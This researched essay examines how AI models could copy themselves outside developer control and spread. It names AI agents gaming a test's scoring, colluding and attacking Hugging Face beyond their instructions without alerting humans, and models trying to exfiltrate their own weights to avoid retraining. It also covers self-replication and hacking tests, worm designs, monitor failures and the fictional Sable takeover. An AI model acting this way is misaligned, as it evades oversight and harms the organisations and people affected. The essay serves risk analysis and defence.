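An AI can most easily come to run outside its developer's control when the developer publishes its weights. Most people who download the weights are lawful operators, but a criminal can run the same file on hijacked servers. The model's training to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone who has the weights can undo it with fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the weights secret, a spy, a hacker or a dishonest employee has to steal them first.

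An AI could also copy itself, either because someone told it to or because doing so would help with a task it was pursuing. A leading model would have to get a very large file past its developer's security, find enough chips to run it, and set up the software there. It could skip most of this by starting extra copies of itself on the developer's own chips without permission. In May 2026, METR reported on the risk of such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies.

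An agent can also spread without its model's weights being copied. Its instructions, its memory (usually notes it has saved for itself) and the rest of its harness are ordinary files that take seconds to send. On a new computer, the agent can continue the same task by sending requests to the model, which stays in the provider's data centre. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers demonstrated a simpler version in 2024, using a piece of text that made AI-powered applications pass the text on to other applications.

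The provider can stop all agents of this kind by closing the accounts they use, if it can identify them. But an agent's files aren't tied to one model. If the agent connects them to an openly available model on a hijacked server, closing accounts no longer stops it. The agent may then be less capable, because it is running on a different model with the same memory and instructions.

| What spreads | What it needs | Who can stop it |
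|---|---|---|
| Weights and harness | Enough hardware to run the model | Whoever can find and shut down each machine |
| Harness and memory only | An ordinary computer and access to a model | The model's provider as well |
| Extra copies inside an AI company | The company's own chips | The company, once it notices |

### Paying for chips and hiding them

METR's "rogue replication" threat model, published in November 2024, describes how copies of an AI might survive and multiply outside its developer's control. It treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The copies would have to escape the developer's control, pay for hardware, hide it from the authorities, and keep multiplying.

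One copy of a small model is cheap to run. Air and colleagues say two of the models they tested each fit on a single A100, an older data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At $1.50 an hour, the chip costs $36 a day, so a copy that earned $72 a day, honestly or by fraud, could pay for itself and a second copy. If every new copy earned as much, the population could keep doubling until it ran out of customers, victims or chips. There is a small precedent for an AI making money without permission. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba, who said an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

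METR thought that hidden clusters of chips would be hard to shut down. If the copies split into hundreds of separate cells, each with its own machines, payment accounts and security precautions, police who found one cell would learn little about the others, and any surviving cell could rebuild the population. Even well-resourced governments have had great trouble eliminating hacker networks and insurgent groups organised this way. The AI wouldn't need superhuman abilities to copy their methods, but its cells would have to avoid making the same mistakes as one another, which could be difficult because copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses.

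METR's staff disagreed about whether a population of rogue AI copies could grow to use more than 10,000 top-end chips. Renting 10,000 H100s would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year at the prices that Air and colleagues give. Copies skilled at fraud might earn that much, but they would have to compete with human criminals who had AI of their own. Chip makers and cloud companies would also check their customers more carefully once they knew that rogue copies were buying. The copies could avoid the rent by stealing computing power, but the chips' owners might notice.

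By Epoch AI's estimates, 10,000 H100s are about 1% of the computing power OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025. Davidson and Houlden's formulas imply that an AI with so few chips would improve its software roughly 15 to 35 times more slowly than the same AI could on OpenAI's research chips. A rogue AI population running on 10,000 H100s could do a lot of damage and be hard to remove, but would be badly placed to win a race to superintelligence.

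Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules since METR published its threat model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for any model able to replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision made this ability a "checkpoint" that didn't require the stricter safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

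METR has shifted its attention towards what happens inside AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists plans for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI, and for ways to measure how well automated monitoring works. The report on rogue deployments followed six months later. An AI inside a company faces fewer obstacles than one that has escaped, because the weights and the chips are already in the same building.

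### Testing the separate skills

The widest-ranging test of the skills an AI would need is AISI's *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities:

- getting hold of the model's weights
- obtaining money or computing power
- setting up a copy on new machines
- keeping those machines and avoiding shutdown

The tasks range from sending a cryptocurrency payment to coordinating a network of machines. AISI ran them in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated services such as payment companies.

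The best of the seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. A rogue AI might not get ten attempts, because a single failed theft of weights could alert the developer.

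The models were good at tasks with clear steps, such as using cloud companies' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching photo of an identity document. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected the identity check to become easier quickly, because better image generators had come out since the test.

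Testing each step separately is better at ruling out self-replication than at showing that a model can do it. If a model can't do one of the essential tasks, it probably can't replicate without help. But a model with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 6% of the time. The scores could also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others recognized the simulation and refused to continue.

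Scores on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues. As models improved at the separate tasks, testing the whole process became more informative.

### From one machine to the next

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, published the first test in which an AI had to break into another machine and set up a working copy of itself there. In an earlier study, a fairly small model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the second machine from the start.

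Palisade made the break-in easy. Each target had one simple security flaw and no other defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. Palisade told the agent which machine to break into and instructed it to make a copy. The agent had to find the flaw, work out how to use it, and decide how to move and start the model. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered questions.

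| Model | Gained full control of the machine | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (openly available) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (openly available) | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models had almost no trouble breaking in, even in 2025. Their success rate rose from 6% to 81% because they got better at moving and starting a very large model. Developers want AI to do this kind of ordinary technical work well, so the ability is hard to limit without making the models less useful. Over a similar period, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

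All these figures leave out attempts in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 10% of the time and GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time, so their success rates across all attempts were 73% and 15%, respectively. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its first-stage attempts, but the refusals were inconsistent, and describing the task as a competition or a safety test could get around them.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models can't reach theirs, so Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. The 81% result therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could spread another developer's model between badly defended machines. It isn't evidence that Claude could steal its own weights from Anthropic, which is a much harder task.

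Palisade then ran the process across a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. A person gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, then installed and started a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it when the fourth copy was ready to continue.

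A complete chain like this was unusual. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the second step succeeded in 9% of attempts and the third in 6%. Many attempts failed because transfers were slow or the agent ran out of room in its working memory. But Palisade hadn't tuned the models or their harnesses for this task, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

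Palisade also built a public simulator that projects what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the simulator's upper limit as 13,000 copies after 12 hours. Starting from one copy, the number would have to double about every 53 minutes, close to the 54 minutes each step of the four-machine chain took.

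This figure assumes unlimited targets. If each copy needed two H100s, as Qwen3.5-122B does, a population doubling every 53 minutes would fill all the world's AI chips in about 20 hours, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how many existed at the end of 2025. Growth would slow much sooner, because few of those chips are in machines that an intruder can reach from the internet. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers with weak enough security is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they didn't test whether an agent could do it.

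Failed attempts would also make a large difference. Suppose every copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes, and a failure costs it only time. Twelve hours allow 13 rounds:

| Attempts that succeed | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| All | 8,200 |
| 81% | 2,200 |
| 33% | 42 |
| 6% | 2 |

The copies would keep multiplying even in the bottom row, but defenders would have days to respond instead of hours.

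Moving the model takes time and attracts attention. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than four hours at a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, so the number of copies could double in 53 minutes only if the machines had fast connections. Making 13,000 copies would mean moving about 1.5 million gigabytes.

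Several security experts were unimpressed. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the agent had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too much hardware to feasibly spread this way, and that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were the more realistic danger. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", although he considered the rapid improvement new. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly, another security expert, pointed out that weaknesses had been planted in the test machines and that moving 100 gigabytes around a company's network would be easy to notice.

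These objections are strong against the figure of 13,000 but weaker against the idea that a few copies could spread unnoticed. Companies that work with AI routinely move huge model files, and Air and colleagues cite a typical delay of ten days before a company detects an intrusion. A slow worm on a badly monitored network could make many copies in that time. Defenders would be far more likely to notice if a worm compromised thousands of servers in one night.

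### Slower worms on cheaper machines

A worm can spread without copying the full model to every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that installed an openly available model only on machines with a suitable chip. On weaker machines, it installed just the harness, which sent its queries to a captured machine that could run the model. This is also file-based spread, but there is no provider that could close an account.

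Researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices, all with common security flaws. After seven days, it had taken control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, and used that information to exploit them.

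That last result is the main difference from older worms. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so installing the right updates stopped it. An AI worm can look for another way in. But this worm spread much more slowly than Palisade's simulator suggests. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every day and a half on average, although growth on such a small network must slow down as the worm runs out of targets. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so defenders looking for it would have found it easily.

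Anthropic tested still cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a model with nine billion weights could get an AI running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. In another experiment, they split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model worked, but slowly, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

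Running on a TV box is easier than spreading from one to the next. Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices, and tasked it with finding the others and installing a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only openly available model they tested that completed the task, reaching all eight machines in four out of five trials. It is larger than the models that could run on a handful of TV boxes. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

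Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Passing notes to later copies already raised small models' success rate at setting up a model from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies can therefore improve as a group by recording what works, even if their weights don't change.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic had set up the experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software started the AI, its instructions were to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. This is a fair criticism of the claim that self-copying AI on household devices is only months away. Real devices often have poor security, but many at least require a login, and a small model that makes mistakes under easy conditions will make more under harder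 ones.

Even by Zhou and Freeman's estimate, such a population would take days to double. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would take two months to become a million, compared with 18 hours at the simulator's pace. A million copies of a small model on TV boxes would also be much less capable than the same number of leading models in data centres. The main danger is that nobody could switch them all off from one place.

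### Whether an AI would try

In all of these tests, people told the AI to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether an AI would do so without being told.

Air and colleagues cite several experiments in which models tried to copy themselves or their weights under particular conditions. In one, over half the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and faced operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

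An AI could start copying itself to help it solve a problem, even if it had no desire to survive. The podcaster Robert Wiblin suggests this motive in discussing METR's report on rogue deployments. He says developers train models to be extremely persistent in solving problems, and models often cheat when a problem is very hard. More chips or more copies would help with many tasks. An agent that started copies for this reason might shut them down when the task ended, or it might leave them running because it had no instructions to shut them down.

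A criminal group could release an AI-driven worm long before any AI escaped on its own. The group could use openly available weights, write the worm's instructions and pick the easiest targets. An AI acting alone would first have to copy its weights out of the developer's systems, and the most capable models have the best-guarded weights and need the most hardware.

A search of the news up to the end of October 2026 found no case of an uncontrolled AI copying itself from machine to machine in the wild. In May, O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with a locally run language model. Such copies could still exist, because a small, hidden population wouldn't be in the news. In the best-known real break-in by AI agents, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents came from one of OpenAI's own tests. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, according to Dwarkesh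 Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*.

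## What a sudden jump would change if copies were already running widely

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers. If an AI had already spread to many other places when it suddenly became far more capable, it would be harder to deal with. How much harder would depend on where the jump happened and which copies got the improvement, because copies elsewhere keep their old weights until somebody replaces them.

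| Where the jump happens | Copies that gain the ability | How soon | Who could reverse it | Warning for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one data centre, with no copies outside | Internal copies, perhaps millions | Minutes | The developer | Possibly none |
| In the laboratory, followed by an ordinary update | Internal copies, then every deployed copy that uses the new weights | Usually weeks, because of testing | The developer, unless customers depend on it too heavily | Testing and a gradual release |
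| In the laboratory, while uncontrolled copies keep their old weights | Internal copies only | Minutes | The developer | Possibly none |
| In one uncontrolled copy, which shares it | Every uncontrolled copy that can run it | Seconds for a harness, hours or days for weights | Nobody | Unusual network traffic, or none |

A jump that stays inside one data centre would still reach very many copies. Data centres ordinarily move data between servers at 100 gigabits a second, so the 500 gigabytes of weights of a model like Kimi K2.6 would reach another server in 40 seconds. The developer could go back to the old weights if it noticed a problem. But Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. If such an AI had tampered with the code that trains its successors, going back one version might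 not be enough.

People outside the company could easily miss a sudden jump while it was happening. In November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, about a year after the speed-up began. A jump that took a few days would be over long before a report like that appeared.

An ordinary update spreads the jump much further, but gives the developer more chances to catch a problem. Developers test leading models for weeks and can offer a new one to a small share of customers first. Restoring the old weights should take about as long as installing the new ones.

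Going back to a weaker model gets harder as people come to depend on the new one. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Paul Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. Together they would be much more powerful than people and could stop anyone from going back. Today's deployed copies have nowhere near that much power, but a company that has replaced its programmers with AI would already find it painful to return to a much weaker model.

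A sudden jump in a laboratory's AI would not make uncontrolled copies more capable if they kept their old weights. The danger is that they could help the new AI. If it escaped or somebody stole its weights, the copies might already have the machines, payment accounts and stolen passwords that it would otherwise have to find for itself.

A jump that an uncontrolled copy found and shared with the others would be the hardest to reverse. It is also the least likely, at least if it requires a lot of training, because uncontrolled copies would have far fewer chips than a leading laboratory. They could more plausibly discover a better harness. The shortage of chips might not prevent them from training the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects, because he guesses it would need only about ten data-centre chips, and uncontrolled copies could easily have that many.

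### How quickly copies could share an improvement

The time it takes to send an improvement depends mostly on whether it changes the weights:

| What the copy receives | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harness | 10 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| Small add-on to the weights | 500 megabytes | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
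| Weights of Kimi K2.6 | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 11 hours |

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in an add-on, a separate and much smaller file. A copy that already has the original weights needs only that file to get the changes.

Sending the improvement to many copies takes longer than sending it to one, but the time doesn't grow in proportion to their number if each copy that receives the file passes it on. Suppose 10,000 copies need the 119-gigabyte file and each has a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The number of copies with the new weights would double every 16 minutes, and all 10,000 would have them in under four hours, compared with 110 days if the copy that found the improvement sent the file to the others one at a time. At 100 megabits a second, passing the file on would take about a day and a half. Reaching a million copies would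 take only six more doublings.

An AI that had to break into each machine first would be slower. Air and colleagues found that each new working copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, so reaching 10,000 would take 7 to 14 hours even if every attempt succeeded and there was always another vulnerable machine. Copies that are already running need only the new file, because the harder problem of finding a suitable machine and getting control of it is already solved.

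Earlier spread makes a later jump more dangerous mainly by leaving defenders less time to respond. An AI could spend months slowly taking over machines while it was too weak to do much with them. If one copy then found a large improvement, the spreading would already be done, and defenders might have hours to react.

The new weights also have to fit in the memory available to each copy. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which runs on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could replace its weights with better ones of the same size, but Kimi K2.6 would need at least seven such chips. If the jump came from a much larger model, most existing copies couldn't use it unless they could combine several machines or reach the model over the internet.

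### Why copies may fail together

Copies of a model share everything training put into the weights, including mistakes. If a badly worded request makes one copy delete a customer's files, the same request will probably make other copies do it too. The copies are much more alike than 10,000 human employees would be, though they won't always act identically, because their instructions, memories and tasks differ and because models choose their words partly at random.

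For example, suppose 10,000 copies each manage payments for a different company, and each has a 1% chance of stealing the money when it gets a good opportunity. If those chances are independent, about 100 copies steal, and the other 9,900 companies find out that they have a problem. If the 1% is instead the chance that the shared weights contain a tendency to steal, there is a 99% chance that no copy steals and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of thefts is the same, but in the second case the companies get no warning.

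Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of AI systems failing together. It covers AI systems in general, not only copies of one model. Christiano worries that training could produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because behaving as its developers want is a good way to get more influence. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen.

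At first, these systems would be useful and look harmless. Some would occasionally fail badly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would fix these problems, but if they were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

Meanwhile, the world would hand more and more of its work to AI, until people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The systems would then have less reason to keep behaving well, because they could gain more from such a catastrophe than from cooperating. Christiano thinks the trigger would probably be a crisis, such as a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in the unfamiliar conditions and make the crisis worse, which would push more systems into conditions they had never met in training. Frightened people would also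 make mistakes.

A sudden jump in capability could lead many copies to conclude on the same day that they could get away with seizing control. Suppose a million deployed copies would each take over their employer's computers if they expected to succeed. As long as they would probably fail, they all behave well, and nobody learns what they would do otherwise. Then an update makes them much more capable. Because they share the same weights, they may all conclude that they would now succeed.

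Slower improvement would be more likely to produce some clumsy attempts along the way. Ord similarly argues that self-improvement would make the jump between released models larger, taking away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do.

Christiano expected AI to be in wide use before such a failure. He thought that if takeoff were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead. A company that relied on thousands of copies to write its code, check its experiments and guard its systems could lose control of all the copies at once, even if none ran outside its data centre.

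Because the copies share weights, a fault that shows up in one is probably present in all of them. A company can therefore test one model very thoroughly and fix every copy with one update, which it can't do with human employees. But it can't easily create a convincing test of what a model would do if it really could take over, and even a perfect record in millions of ordinary conversations is little evidence of how it would act then.

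Similar faults can also undermine safeguards. Companies often use several layers of protection in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that how well this works depends on how independently the layers fail. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and the second and third add nothing.

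### An AI that spreads before it improves

In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, the AI becomes superintelligent first and spreads afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story with the opposite order in their 2025 book. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, it goes like this:

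- A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips overnight to solve mathematical problems. Sable works out how to influence its own next round of training, so that later copies will hide their abilities and work together.
- Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. The deployed copies begin to coordinate, steal the eight-terabyte file of weights, and get hold of 2,000 chips. One copy that nobody monitors now directs the others.
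- Sable tries to improve itself and gives up. More training might change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand.
- It secretly replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public. The copies of Sable-mini spend the next months earning money, manipulating people and sabotaging rival AI projects. Sable later causes a pandemic that makes people depend on its copies for treatment.
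- Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own thinking well enough to rewrite itself safely. It then improves very quickly and becomes a superintelligence.

The copies give Sable three years of influence before its jump. By then they treat patients, run factories and control robots, so Sable doesn't have to spread after becoming superintelligent. The jump matters mainly because it lets Sable do without people.

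Little of this power in the story also depends on uncontrolled copies. The 2,000 stolen chips are only 1% as many as Galvanic used for one night's test. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold at most 20 copies of the eight-terabyte weights. Sending the weights to another site would take 18 hours at one gigabit a second. Most of Sable's reach comes from copies that customers run willingly, and that Galvanic could update or withdraw if it realised what the copies were doing. Sable therefore has to avoid raising suspicion in millions of conversations with the public for years, which seems much harder than stealing the weights.

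Sable is also different from today's models. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a video retelling of the story, quotes the book's description of the overnight run as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". The video instead has many separate copies that reason in words. The video's makers argue that more capable versions of existing models might be enough for a dangerous situation. But separate copies have to tell one another what they have found, which takes time and leaves messages that somebody could read.

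Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations, and predict only that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI. The scenario is therefore no evidence that an AI would take three years, or that it would succeed in staying hidden. But it does suggest a reason copies might not immediately share every improvement. Sable refuses to train itself further because it might end up with different goals, and an uncontrolled copy might refuse new weights from another copy for the same reason. It would more readily accept a new harness, which leaves the weights unchanged.

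### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, is the best evidence so far on how readily copies act together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

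A few agents were already exchanging messages when another agent, unaware of them, started what became the main message board. It had correctly concluded that it couldn't solve its problem in the permitted way, and it posted a request for ideas on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems are impossible, so many agents had the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

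According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, within four hours the agents had developed a method that worked for every problem. But they had read a paper about the test and thought the scoring program would check how they got their answers, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

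This is a good example of a shared mistake. The agents had read the same paper, about 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and they kept repeating the belief to one another. Having hundreds of members didn't help the group reach the right answer.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

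| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get at the scoring program or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

An AI did the sorting and METR had no time to check it carefully, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and many took absurdly extreme steps to do it, with no sign in the results that they were trying to take over or to survive.

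One agent's discovery could, within hours, change what hundreds of others did. Early on 11 July, when about a fifth of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack, one of them made a breakthrough and another posted instructions for repeating it. Participation soon rose above 90%. A group that had been stuck could suddenly do something new, even though no weights had changed and the agents hadn't become more intelligent. If uncontrolled copies found a better harness, they could presumably pass it on in much the same way.

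To help the group, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. One agent near the end of its budget gave its notes to a copy that had the same problem and more time left. That copy then directed a large part of the group's work. METR didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

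Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another objected to a plan to email a researcher, and the group then dropped the plan. But such doubts rarely stopped an agent from taking part. METR found only three to six cases of agents considering alerting a human, and none did.

The agents cooperated imperfectly. They set up rules for sharing equipment and then ignored them, overwrote one another's work, and sometimes confused one agent with another. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

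Another 1,200 copies might not behave like this. The main model was unusually persistent, and OpenAI never intended to release it. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain part of their enthusiasm. Only a small share of the agents in the test joined the message board, and METR studied only those that did. Still, nobody had told these agents to form a group or attack a real company, so copies can start working together on a large scale without being told to.

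METR's own investigation had to rely on an AI that might share the agents' faults. There was far too much material for people to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When METR asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents had approved it. METR found no evidence that either analysis agent was lying. But a company that used copies of a model to watch one another could run into the same problem, and might not check the copies' conclusions as carefully.

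### Why outside copies might matter less

Uncontrolled copies would probably play only a small part in a sudden jump, partly because they would fall behind. If a laboratory is moving at twice its old pace, a copy that left six months ago has missed what would once have been a year of progress. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the best AI's lead over any rival a few months behind, and it would also widen that AI's lead over escaped copies of its earlier versions.

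If the laboratory's AI jumped ahead while uncontrolled copies kept their old weights, defenders would have better models than the copies they were looking for. This would be a strong defense, provided that the new AI was trustworthy and its weights stayed in the laboratory. It would not help if the problem came from a jump inside a laboratory or from an ordinary update that went wrong, because the AI that defenders would want to use would be the one causing the problem.

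Uncontrolled copies would also be short of hardware, so they probably couldn't train a much better model or run a much larger one. The shortage would be less of an obstacle to improving their harness, which needs no new chips. A laboratory's internal and deployed copies don't have this problem, since the developer and its customers are paying for the hardware.

A further objection is that copying alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. Live Science mentions a 2025 study which argued that an AI's goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself. A million copies that only answer questions about cooking are indeed no threat. But in July, persistence and the ability to exchange messages were enough to turn separate agents into a group that could do more than any of them alone.

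The copies might also disagree. Different memories and instructions could make them diverge over time, and an AI might not trust a message from another copy, let alone a new set of weights. The July agents are some evidence against relying on such disagreement. They argued about methods and got in one another's way, yet over 90% of those active on the message board when the attack took off joined it. Copies that had run separately for years might cooperate less, but nobody has tested that.

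Finally, somebody might notice the copies early. Sending new weights to thousands of them creates a lot of traffic, and even a quiet group has to communicate. At OpenAI, traffic from agents that were already exchanging messages made an internal system fail on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests and wiped the system on 6 July, then restarted the experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face didn't lock them out until 13 July.

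Early detection therefore works better against slow spread than against a fast jump. Companies could have months to find a network of uncontrolled copies before it learned anything new. If they hadn't removed it by then, the copies could share a better harness in seconds, and companies would notice the extra traffic too late to stop them.

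## Whether a widely copied AI could be found and switched off in time

Most copies of today's leading models would be easy to switch off. Internal and deployed copies run in data centres, where the developer or its business partners can stop the software or cut the power. Noticing that something is wrong and deciding to act would be harder. Almost everyone would agree to switch off uncontrolled copies, but somebody would have to find them first.

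### Insurgents with a shrinking share of the chips

People on AI safety forums disagree about how much it would matter if uncontrolled copies survived. One side follows METR, which compared hidden clusters of copies to insurgent cells. If police found and switched off 95% of the copies, and the rest doubled in number every month, the population would return to its old size in just over four months. Police would have to find every cluster to eliminate the copies permanently.

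The other side replies that nobody needs to find every cell, because the copies would have a shrinking share of the world's chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. A rogue population with 10,000 of them would have had about one in 1,500, and defenders using 1% of the world's chips to look for the copies would have had 15 times as many as the copies did. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the population stays the same size, its share falls to about one in 10,000 after two years. To keep its share, it would have to increase its computing power 2.6-fold each year by paying for or stealing more chips.

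Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. Insurgents can survive for decades without coming close to winning a war, and copies with too few chips to reach superintelligence first could still commit fraud or attack hospitals. Even with more chips, defenders would still need to know which computers to search and have permission to search them.

The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that might choose to hide. Like Sable, it decides that making a more capable version of itself is too risky because its goals might change, so it escapes instead. Such an AI would be hard to remove, but it would stop improving while the laboratories moved ahead. The shrinking-share argument is strongest in this case, as long as the laboratories stay in control of their own AI.

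### Three last resorts

The physical scientist Michael Vermeer considered what the United States could do if the search failed and the copies threatened human survival. His paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), covered only methods that could work worldwide and that one country could use at short notice.

| Option | What it would do | What it would miss | What it would cost |
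|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage electronics and power grids | Shielded machines and backups | Possible nuclear war, and the loss of electricity over huge areas |
| Shutting down the internet | Make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate | Copies already running, and private or satellite links | Severe disruption to finance, emergency services and much else |
| AI sent against the rogue AI | Delete the copies or use up their computing power | Copies that can outwit it | Perhaps a second AI that nobody controls |

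A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken it tenfold, and data centres are often built much like that. The attack might therefore destroy many household devices but spare the chips that run the most capable copies, although it could still cut off their electricity.

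Each nuclear explosion would produce a nearly full-strength electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Portugal. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

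**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

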